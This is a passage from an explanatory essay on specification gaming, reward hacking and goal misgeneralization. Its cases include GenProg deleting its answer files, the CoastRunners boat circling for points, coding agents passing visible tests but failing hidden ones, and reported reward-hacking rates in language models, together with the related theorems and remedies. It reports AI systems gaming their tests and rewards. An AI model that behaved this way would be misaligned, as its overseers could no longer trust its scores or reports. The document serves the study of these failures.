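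In another experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and without them the test gave every program full marks. In a third project, the experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses none. Lehman and colleagues write that the researchers eventually obtained working repairs in every case by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

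### The circuit that picked up a radio signal

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady frequency, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe the experiment. A computer connected ten transistors in different ways through programmable switches, and it tested each arrangement as a physical circuit. For any output above 60 Hz, the fitness function was

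fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a constant and *f* is the average frequency over twenty samples. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady signal, and the last factor is largest when the frequency equals the target of 25 kHz. A circuit with a frequency below 60 Hz scored only *a*.

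Layzell deliberately included the term *a*, which rewards a strong output even if it is only noise. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so in his preliminary experiments, which rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to improve on. Rewarding any strong signal gave it a starting point. This worked in 10 of the 20 runs, producing circuits that came within 1% of the target frequency.

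Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when the experimenters examined them with an oscilloscope. These circuits were using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. A longer sample or a shielded room might have ruled these circuits out, but Bird and Layzell were more interested in the radio than in preventing it. They regarded it as a rare example of a device that had acquired a new sense without anyone specifying what it should detect.

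Wiener usually imagined a maker who forgets to state something. Layzell knew that his formula would reward noise, but he could not foresee where a suitable signal would come from. Some of his successful oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. To exclude such results in advance, he would have had to list every physical effect in the room that might influence a circuit.

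### What a collection of such stories can show

Researchers used to pass most of these stories on by word of mouth. They would fix the bug, run the experiment again and publish the version that worked. To preserve the stories, Lehman and his fellow organisers sent a call to mailing lists for researchers in the field. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which they described as "greatest hits". Those behind each chosen submission became co-authors. Not all of the anecdotes are about specification gaming, since some concern legitimate solutions that were better than expected and others concern resemblances to living things. Four more that do fit come from quite different fields:

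| Task | Gap in the criterion or simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design a system of lenses | no limit on thickness | a lens more than 20 metres thick |
| Find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | nothing to keep the atoms apart | every atom at the same point |
| Brake an aircraft gently as it lands | very large forces could register as zero | enormous braking force with a perfect score |
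| Learn which foods are poisonous | food and poison always alternated | networks that ignored the food and alternated too |

The physicists who had supplied the model of carbon corrected it, and the search then found a solution that broke another physical law. At that point they ended the collaboration.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of specification gaming examples in April 2018. She merged several existing lists into one spreadsheet, left out behaviour that was merely surprising, and let anyone submit new cases through a form. The list opened with 30 examples, and contributors later added 20 more. Her list and Lehman and colleagues' collection are not independent evidence, because their anecdotes were among her sources. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that people game specifications too, as when a student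 copies homework to get a good mark.

Together, these cases show that the behaviour occurs across different methods. It appeared in Lenat's self-modifying rules, in simulated animals and in physical circuits over about two decades, and Krakovna's list adds systems trained by reinforcement learning, including a racing boat that never finished its race. Fifty different loopholes suggest that careful people regularly overlook something, even though each loophole looks obvious afterwards. This weakens the objection that the experimenter in any one case should simply have closed the loophole.

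The cases still don't give a rate, because nobody counted the experiments. Fifty cases would be alarming among five hundred experiments but negligible among five million. Cases that embarrassed someone or that nobody noticed are also missing, so the true number must be higher. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the diversity and abundance of their anecdotes that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, since they have long experience of the field, but an open call for surprising stories would bring in plenty even if surprises were rare. They themselves suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised.

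Success stories have the same limitation. Looking back on GenProg in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues value it chiefly as an existence proof that a computer could generate useful repairs automatically. The empty list shows that a computer could also generate a useless repair that passes the test, but neither example shows how often such results occur. Even Bird and Layzell, who report that half their runs succeeded, do not say how many of the others produced radios.

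To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose the tasks before they know the results, then judge them by a criterion the system was not optimising. Smith, Barr and colleagues did this with GenProg and another repair tool, using a public benchmark of 998 bugs. They wanted to distinguish correct repairs from those that pass the available tests but break something the tests do not cover. Earlier evaluations could not do this because they judged each repair by the same tests that had guided it. Other researchers have checked the output of GenProg and three more tools against formal specifications of what each program should do. In the situations they studied, the tools were significantly more likely to accept a spurious repair than to produce a real one.

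## A boat that never finished its race

Experimenters usually wrote the faulty formula themselves in the evolutionary experiments, but in the best-known case from reinforcement learning, the racing boat on Krakovna's list, the formula came with the game. In 2016 OpenAI was training agents on computer games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

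Most people who play CoastRunners think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would reflect good racing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained an agent on the score.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing after the boat had knocked them over. It steered in a large circle, timing its movement to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. No boat could score that much by completing the course normally, so better racing would not have fixed the problem.

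OpenAI's assumption was reasonable for human players. They hit targets on the way to the finish, so a high score probably did go with good racing. But people also start the game wanting to win the race, and the score only has to make that more interesting, whereas the agent was trained on the score alone.

The case supports Wiener's central claim. Before the agent did anything surprising, OpenAI had shown what it wanted by choosing the game for a racing benchmark, and the gap in the criterion is easy to identify. The case also fits his claim about rules, because the agent did only what the software allowed, which included ramming other boats and driving the wrong way. Like the evolutionary cases, it doesn't show how often such failures occur, because OpenAI did not report results for the benchmark's other games.

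Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind (2020) treated the targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward on the way to a goal that makes the task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best, but one kind, called potential-based, does not. In its simplest form, the designer gives each position a value and rewards only the change in value:

shaping reward = value of new position − value of old position

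If the value is the distance along the course in metres, a boat that moves from 100 to 130 earns 30 points and loses them when it circles back to 100. Every closed loop adds up to zero, so circling in the lagoon would have earned the boat nothing. The targets in CoastRunners gave points for each hit and never took them back. This repair would have needed a separate reward for finishing, and it would not have stopped the boat from ramming other boats on the way.

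Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could also evaluate the agent's attempts, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They saw that this last method could fail too, because if most racing games penalize driving off the road only slightly, the agent might conclude that it matters little when the stakes are higher.

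### The bottle factory

The bottle factory that Wiener imagined in 1960 is a similar failure in an ordinary business. Its instruction is to maximise productivity, and unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but some simple ones show how the harm depends on what the factory can do. Suppose customers will buy 1,000 bottles at a price of 3, each bottle costs 1 to make, and unsold bottles are worthless:

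profit = 3 × bottles sold − 1 × bottles made

| Bottles made | Bottles sold | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | −1,000 |

Each bottle up to 1,000 adds 2 to profit, and each bottle after that reduces it by 1. An owner whose old machinery could make at most 1,000 bottles would have seen output and profit only rise together. If he bought machinery that could make 4,000 and gave it the same instruction, he would turn a profit of 2,000 into a loss of 1,000. The new machinery follows the instruction no more literally than the old machinery did, but it does more harm because it is more capable.

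This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". The law also applies to people. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

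*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* also has a simple formula for how this happens when a system learns its reward from people's preferences. The learned reward is a mixture of what people really want and a spurious feature that happened to go with it in the data:

reward = *α* × true quality + (1 − *α*) × spurious feature

Suppose *α* is 0.8, so the reward depends mostly on quality. An answer with a quality of 8 and a spurious feature of 2 earns 6.4 + 0.4 = 6.8. As long as the spurious feature stays below 10, it adds less than 2 points, and the better answer will usually score higher. But if a system raises the spurious feature to 20, an answer with a quality of only 5 earns 4 + 4 = 8. People who had checked the reward on ordinary answers would have had little reason to distrust it.

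### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

The bottle factory is one invented case. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked under what conditions an incomplete goal is bound to do harm. They introduced the problem through the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because that included his food.

In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's proxy includes only some of them. The attributes depend on the same limited resources, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its proxy for as long as it can.

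Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and values the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. The proxy mentions only revenue and engagement, since they are easier to measure. The following figures, which assume that no attribute can fall below zero, illustrate what happens if the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

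| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for the designer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best point for the proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designer gains, because revenue and engagement were low and raising them adds more to the total than the small loss of diversity takes away. After the middle row, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start.

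Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. If some diversity remained, the system could give up a little of it and use the freed attention to gain revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled yet. In Wiener's factory, the proxy leaves out the owner's money, and the factory converts it into bottles until he has none.

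This does not always make the person worse off, because the minimum might be tolerable. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 4 in the example, the system would end with about 5.8 for each of the other two and a total of 19.7. That is well above the starting value of 16 and nearly the best possible result, even though the proxy is just as incomplete. A floor that the system cannot lower is a constraint in Wiener's sense, and here it produces most of the improvement that a complete criterion would have.

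The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually have this effect, since each additional unit of revenue is worth less and requires giving up more of everything else. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. If its minimum is low enough, full optimisation will end at least as badly as any outcome we name, whichever method the robot uses and whichever attributes the proxy mentions.

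Several of these assumptions often fail in practice. Real training stops when the budget runs out, which may be long before the harmful stage. Some improvements make nothing else worse, and new technology can relax the limits on resources. Laws and physical limits also keep many things from falling very far. But the model is optimistic in assuming that the robot can raise its proxy only by producing more of what the proxy is meant to measure. Layzell's circuits picked up a radio signal instead of oscillating, so they lacked even the attribute his formula was supposed to measure.

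Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then examined two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This requires it to protect a presumably large set of things that nobody has listed. In the second, a person checks the results at regular intervals and then changes the proxy or switches the robot off. If the robot may waste resources, no checking schedule guarantees a gain, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. If it wastes nothing, a person who always names the attributes that currently matter most can guarantee improvement, but only if the world does not change too much between checks.

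That condition is a mathematical version of Wiener's warning about speed. Suppose the bottle factory makes 100 bottles a day. An owner who checks every week finds 700 bottles at the first check and 1,400 at the second, when he sees that he has too many and stops with a profit of 1,600. If he checks only after thirty days, he finds 3,000 bottles and no profit. If the factory is ten times as fast, he finds 7,000 bottles and a loss of 4,000 at his first weekly check. The owner can always switch the factory off, but he has to check more often as it gets faster.

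### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues set a stricter standard. They wanted to know when improving a proxy could never make things worse, whatever route the training took. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that

proxy reward of A > proxy reward of B, but true reward of A < true reward of B

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and moving to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

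They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will clean the attic rather than the other two rooms, although the owner would get twice as much value from those two. That makes the proxy hackable. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom gives an unhackable proxy, because the robot loses at least as much reward by skipping either room as the owner could gain from a clean kitchen.

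Ignoring differences in value can likewise be harmless or harmful. Suppose the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, and the proxy counts each as 1. The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, and so does the owner, by 2.5 to 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the owner prefers the kitchen, and the proxy becomes hackable. Whether the proxy is safe therefore depends on exact values that the designer may not know.

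Even the safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A always cleans only the attic, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. A scores 1 on the proxy and B scores 0.9, but the owner gets 1 from A and 1.9 from B. The proxy worked before only because the robot had to clean a room completely or not at all, so it could not give up a small part of one room for the whole of another.

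Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a system can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The other gives every policy the same score, which makes it safe but as useless as the constant formula that Samuel worried about. The result still holds if the choice is limited to policies that come close to the highest possible proxy reward.

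The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies. As long as at least two of them behave differently, some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither useless nor a copy of the true reward's ranking. But a designer would still have to find that proxy, and would need to know a good deal about the true reward to recognise it.

These theorems apply to settings with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the present state and action. The larger limitation, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, is that the definition counts every pair of policies, however unlikely. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would get a low proxy reward and a high true one. The possibility of such a robot makes the dishwashing reward hackable, even though training is unlikely to produce one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of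 hacking", and add that, as of 2022, people who took some care had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

A later definition comes closer to what designers worry about. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, starts from a policy already in use, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Optimising the proxy can break that correlation and leave the true reward lower than it was under the original policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting formal definition, in which a correlated proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the original policy. The 2025 paper calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The bottle factory meets it. Output and profit rise together on the old machinery, and maximising output on the new machinery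 leaves the owner with less than he had. CoastRunners probably meets it too, if the way humans play is treated as the original policy.

The theorems suggest that a proxy alone can rarely make people as sure of a machine's purpose as Wiener wanted. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend restricting what a system can do or how hard it optimises. They would train a policy on a learned reward in a safe setting, then test the policy itself before deploying it.

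### Minsky's servants

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in 1984 that the greater the range of methods we leave to whatever serves us, "the more we expose ourselves to accidents and incidents". The remark comes from his afterword to Vinge's *True Names* (1984), a science-fiction story that Bluejay Books republished that year. People usually quote the wording in Minsky's *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), a web version that he considerably revised but that still carries the date 1 October 1984. In a different version with the same date, on MIT's server, he makes the same point in slightly different words.

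Minsky was writing about programs that did not yet exist. He expected people to stop writing detailed instructions and express their wishes through gestures and examples, which "intention-understanding" programs would turn into working software. He warned that we might then discover too late that a program had misinterpreted our goals, and he cited Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. He also doubted that people have clear wishes for a program to understand, writing in the revised version that "our goals themselves are ambiguous". This is a problem for Wiener's advice to spell out our purposes in full, which assumes that we know them.

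The definition of hackability supports one reading of Minsky's remark. Adding policies to a set doesn't remove any pair that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, so giving a system more options can make a safe proxy unsafe but can't make an unsafe one safe. This concerns only whether accidents are possible, and experiments are needed to show whether more capable systems have more of them.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on specification gaming. They trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, blood glucose control, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these settings, each differing from the true reward in a known way, so they could train an agent on a proxy and measure the true reward separately.

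They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their neural networks, the precision of their actions, the accuracy of their observations, and the length of their training. Larger networks and more precise actions widen the range of methods available to an agent, which is what Minsky had in mind. Better observations and longer training help an agent use the range it already has.

In one traffic task, some cars had to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward depended on journey times, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway did not have to slow down. In a made-up example with ten cars, if the car merges and they all travel at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If it stops and never arrives while the other nine travel at 25, the average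 rises to 22.5.

In Riverraid, the true reward was for staying alive and moving smoothly, but the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rose early in training, but further training raised the proxy and lowered the true reward. Someone who tested the agent early would have concluded that the proxy was sound, as the owner of the old bottle factory would have.

The true reward fell as the proxy reward rose for five of the nine proxies. For four proxies, the shift was sudden: a slightly more capable agent behaved quite differently, and its true reward dropped sharply. In the traffic task, nobody could predict from a small network that merges properly that a larger one will block the ramp. Wiener's bottle factory is easier to manage because its losses grow gradually and the owner could notice the first unsold bottles.

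These results support Minsky only in part, because greater capability did no such damage with the other four proxies. The researchers also chose rewards they knew were faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. Their agents were small networks, each trained from scratch for a single task, and none could read a description of what its designers wanted.

### Capability and gaming in language models

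Language models can read such a description, and recent results with them are mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) predicted that reward hacking might become more common as more capable models learned more sophisticated exploits. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which this happened. In one training environment, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) ended with hacking rates of 8%, 48% and 65%, respectively.

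The researchers also used direct questions to measure how much each model had learned about how its evaluator worked. This score rose from 0.10 to 0.62 and 0.78 over the same three sizes. The smallest model may have behaved well only because it had not learned what the evaluator rewarded. OLMo and Llama models similar in size to the middle Qwen model had similar hacking rates, between 45% and 50%, so the effect is not unique to Qwen.

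Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite relation in programs that write software. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. The measure of gaming was

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

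Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. The more capable models, as measured by the general knowledge exam MMLU, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores. Even the strongest had a gap, and giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably remove it. In some settings the worst gaps grew.

The gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded also grew with task size, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those of over 25,000, where at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Longer programs leave an agent more choices about how to build them, so this is some support for Minsky. But program length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

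The gap is a flawed measure of gaming, because a weak programmer who honestly tries to build a database may also create a gap by producing parts that work separately but not together. Such a program shows that the tests were an incomplete criterion, but it is much weaker evidence that weaker models are more inclined to exploit tests. Their larger gaps may be mostly due to worse programming.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how well each criterion rewards honest work. In CoastRunners, no amount of racing skill could score as high as circling in the lagoon, and in the traffic task, merging lowered the average speed. In cases like these, a more capable agent is more likely to find the exploit and has no better alternative. In SpecBench, a correct program also passes every visible test, so a model that can write one can't raise its score by taking a shortcut. Greater capability can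 therefore reduce gaming even though the tests remain incomplete.

If so, designers should be able to benefit from larger models by improving the reward, and *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a larger model and a better reward worked better together than either did alone. But even the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had a hacking rate of 11.9% with the better reward. Using a larger reward model, which scores outputs in place of people, is not a reliable remedy either. *HARVE* (2026) compared eight reward models and found that one with 20 billion parameters was easier to fool than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

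## An agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin

The boat in CoastRunners went wrong because its score was a poor stand-in for racing. In another game, CoinRun, the reward matched what the experimenters wanted, but the trained agent still did something else. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen, so it can generate as many levels as researchers need.

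In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin at a random spot the character could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

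This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system trained on a correct criterion competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. If the agent had got stuck or run into monsters, that would only show that its skills did not carry over to the new levels. You can tell this failure from specification gaming by scoring the system on its original criterion. The boat outscored human players on its criterion, while the CoinRun agent did badly on its own.

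### What the agent had learned

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than a crude program that just moved right and sometimes jumped. That program collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The researchers thought the 3.63-point difference could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

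Armstrong and one of his co-authors worked for a company with a remedy to promote, so they had a reason to make the ordinary agent look bad. But Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same thing independently. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost exactly the same reward, so it had evidently been picking up coins by accident.

"Run right" is still an interpretation, since an agent heading for the end wall would behave the same way. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

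The agent was trained using an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the actor's learning. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. Although the reward depended only on the coin, the actor had learned to run right and the critic had learned to predict high reward near the wall.

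### An agent that could see its reward falling

The CoinRun agent could not find out during its test that it was making a mistake, but Shah and colleagues describe another agent that could. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere.

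The agent skilfully followed the anti-expert past every obstacle and lost more and more reward. It did far worse than if it had moved at random, which would usually have scored about 0 or 1. Yet its inputs included the reward it had just received, so it had enough information to stop following and explore. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It lost much less reward this way, because an incompetent agent does not steadily seek out the worst result.

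### Why training did not settle on the coin

Training compares behaviour only on the situations that occur in training. In the ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that goes for the coin and an agent that runs right make much the same moves and collect the same 10 points:

| Position of the coin | Reward for going to the coin | Reward for running right |
|---|---|---|
| right-hand end (all training levels) | 10 | 10 |
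| elsewhere, on the runner's path | 10 | 10 |
| elsewhere, off the runner's path | 10 | 0 |

When an agent reaches the coin, training reinforces the moves that led there. Those moves went both right and towards the coin, so the update strengthens both tendencies. The case in the last row would separate them, but it never occurs in training. Training on a hundred thousand levels does not help, because they differ in everything except the position of the coin.

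Something other than the reward must therefore determine which of the two goals the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn whichever goal is easier, either because it depends on simpler features or because it gives more frequent guidance. An agent can run right without being able to recognise a coin. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When later offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Pursuing either the colour or the shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference came from the network and the training method. Nobody had specified whether the colour or the shape mattered, so it isn't clear which choice was right.

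The agent does not learn during the test, so even if it loses the reward by missing the coin, it makes the same mistake in the next level.

This explanation implies that a few levels from the last row should make a difference. Langosco and colleagues tried this by placing the coin at random in a share of the training levels. A share of just 2% greatly improved the result, and larger shares helped further. If running right finds a randomly placed coin half the time, its average reward in such a mixture is

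0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9

while going to the coin earns 10. A difference of 1% is small, but it always points the same way, and previously there was none. Shah and colleagues needed even less variety. They trained agents on coins that appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and these agents could then find coins anywhere.

The repair does not always work so easily. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, so going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent may therefore fail to learn the right goal even when the reward distinguishes it from the wrong one in some training levels.

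*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to give the rare levels more influence on training. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it actually gets. Running right has a regret of 0 on an ordinary level and 10 on a level where it misses the coin. Training that aims to keep the largest regret small must account for the second kind of level, however rare it is. But somebody still has to include such levels, which means thinking of the feature that might change. With CoinRun this is easy in hindsight. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if a training environment fits two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere, though the proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

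### Turner's argument about reward

Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on the theory of reinforcement learning, drew a broader conclusion in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He thought reinforcement learning would not generally produce agents that want reward for its own sake and would choose it over doing the task. Many researchers expected this of any sufficiently clever agent, and Turner argued that the word "reward" had misled them.

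His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press makes the robot more likely to do the same thing again in similar situations. Over time this strengthens the parts of the robot that recognise trash, pick it up and carry it to the can. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but its training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek the button. A robot that steers towards tidy rooms also has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to press buttons and less trash would end up in the can.

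Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that this does not mean it selects agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training also selects for reaching red objects. He added that evolution selected for leaving descendants without producing creatures that care mainly about that. He also argued that theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward do not apply, because they require the agent to explore so thoroughly that a robot in the real world would soon destroy itself.

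CoinRun fits this argument, although the agent there never had to choose between the coin and the reward. The agent that followed the anti-expert is better evidence, because the reward was among its inputs and it kept following as the reward fell.

One reply is that the argument covers too few systems. *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that plan. A chess program that searches for checkmate uses its criterion every time it chooses a move. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world to plan with, and Langosco's agents were trained this way. But planning helps only if the planner can consult the true criterion, as a chess program can, and a planner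 that relied on the CoinRun critic would head for the wall.

Another reply is that language models, which Turner's essay explicitly did not analyse, are trained on text about reward and machines that seek it before their reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen an existing tendency to seek reward, which the trash robot lacked. Turner has since accepted this point and thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

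His answer about selection can also be used against him. If training cannot tell the intended goal from anything that always accompanies it, then it cannot rule out an agent that wants reward, which would do equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accordingly treats tampering with the reward as one kind of goal misgeneralization. Turner's case that this is unlikely rests on his view, which he called "weakly held", that an agent learns to value things like tidy rooms first.

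### Whether Wiener's account had room for this

The CoinRun agent does not fit Wiener's 1964 description of a machine that pursues its criterion to the letter. Its criterion was to get the coin, which was also what the researchers intended, but the agent learned to run right instead. Wiener's advice to make sure that we put the right purpose into the machine would not have helped, because the researchers had already done so.

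Wiener's 1954 warning about the djinnee fits better. Its strong reading needed a clear case of a machine with a sound criterion pursuing a different end when conditions changed, and CoinRun provides one. "Pursuing" here describes only the agent's behavior. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition does not require a system to represent a goal internally or desire anything. Unlike the djinnee, who had decided to kill his rescuer, the agent was only doing what had always worked in training.

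Wiener's chess machine may turn "without notice" into a machine doing something else. The agent resembles it in one respect, since nothing in its training record revealed the problem. But the agent did not change, because it had been running to the right all along. Wiener's remedy of building in the rules as constraints would not have helped either, because the game's software enforced its rules throughout and running past a coin is a legal move.

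Wiener did not explain how a machine could learn something different from the criterion it was given, but his account of learning allows for it. His game-playing machine uses the record of past games to decide how much weight to give each feature of a position, and it chooses moves using those weights. If two sets of weights fit the record equally well, the machine may end up with the wrong one.

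Shah and colleagues show this failure in a system of almost exactly this kind. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for three features that reproduce the past choices of a customer, Alice. With night counted as 1 and day as 0, her real preferences and the weights that the assistant happens to find are:

Alice = −1 × cost − 5 × stops − 3 × night

assistant = 1 × cost − 5 × stops + 2 × night

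The first three flights in this table are one of the two past choices in their example, and the last two are an invented test:

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Time | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice: A (Alice took this) | 7 | 0 | night | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: B | 4 | 1 | night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: C | 8 | 1 | day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: D | 3 | 0 | day | −3 | 3 |
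| New choice: E | 9 | 0 | night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank flight A first because it was the only one without a stop. The other past choice has the same pattern, so the assistant reproduces every choice it has seen. But it has learned weights that favor expensive night flights. When offered D and E, it books E, which Alice would like much less than D.

The same could happen in Wiener's machine. If command of the board and mobility had always risen together in the games it won, no one could tell from the record which of them mattered. Samuel described the list of features he gave his checkers program as "redundant and incomplete", and when features are redundant, different weights can produce the same scores. The ideas needed to describe goal misgeneralization were therefore available by 1959.

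Wiener came close to describing this failure in 1954. He wrote that a learning chess machine would depend on the quality of its opponents, and that badly chosen ones might more or less ruin it, as the wrong riders ruin a horse. He recommended a wide variety of good players, which is essentially the remedy that worked in CoinRun. But he was thinking of how well the machine would play, and did not suggest that a narrow set of opponents might teach it to pursue a goal other than winning.

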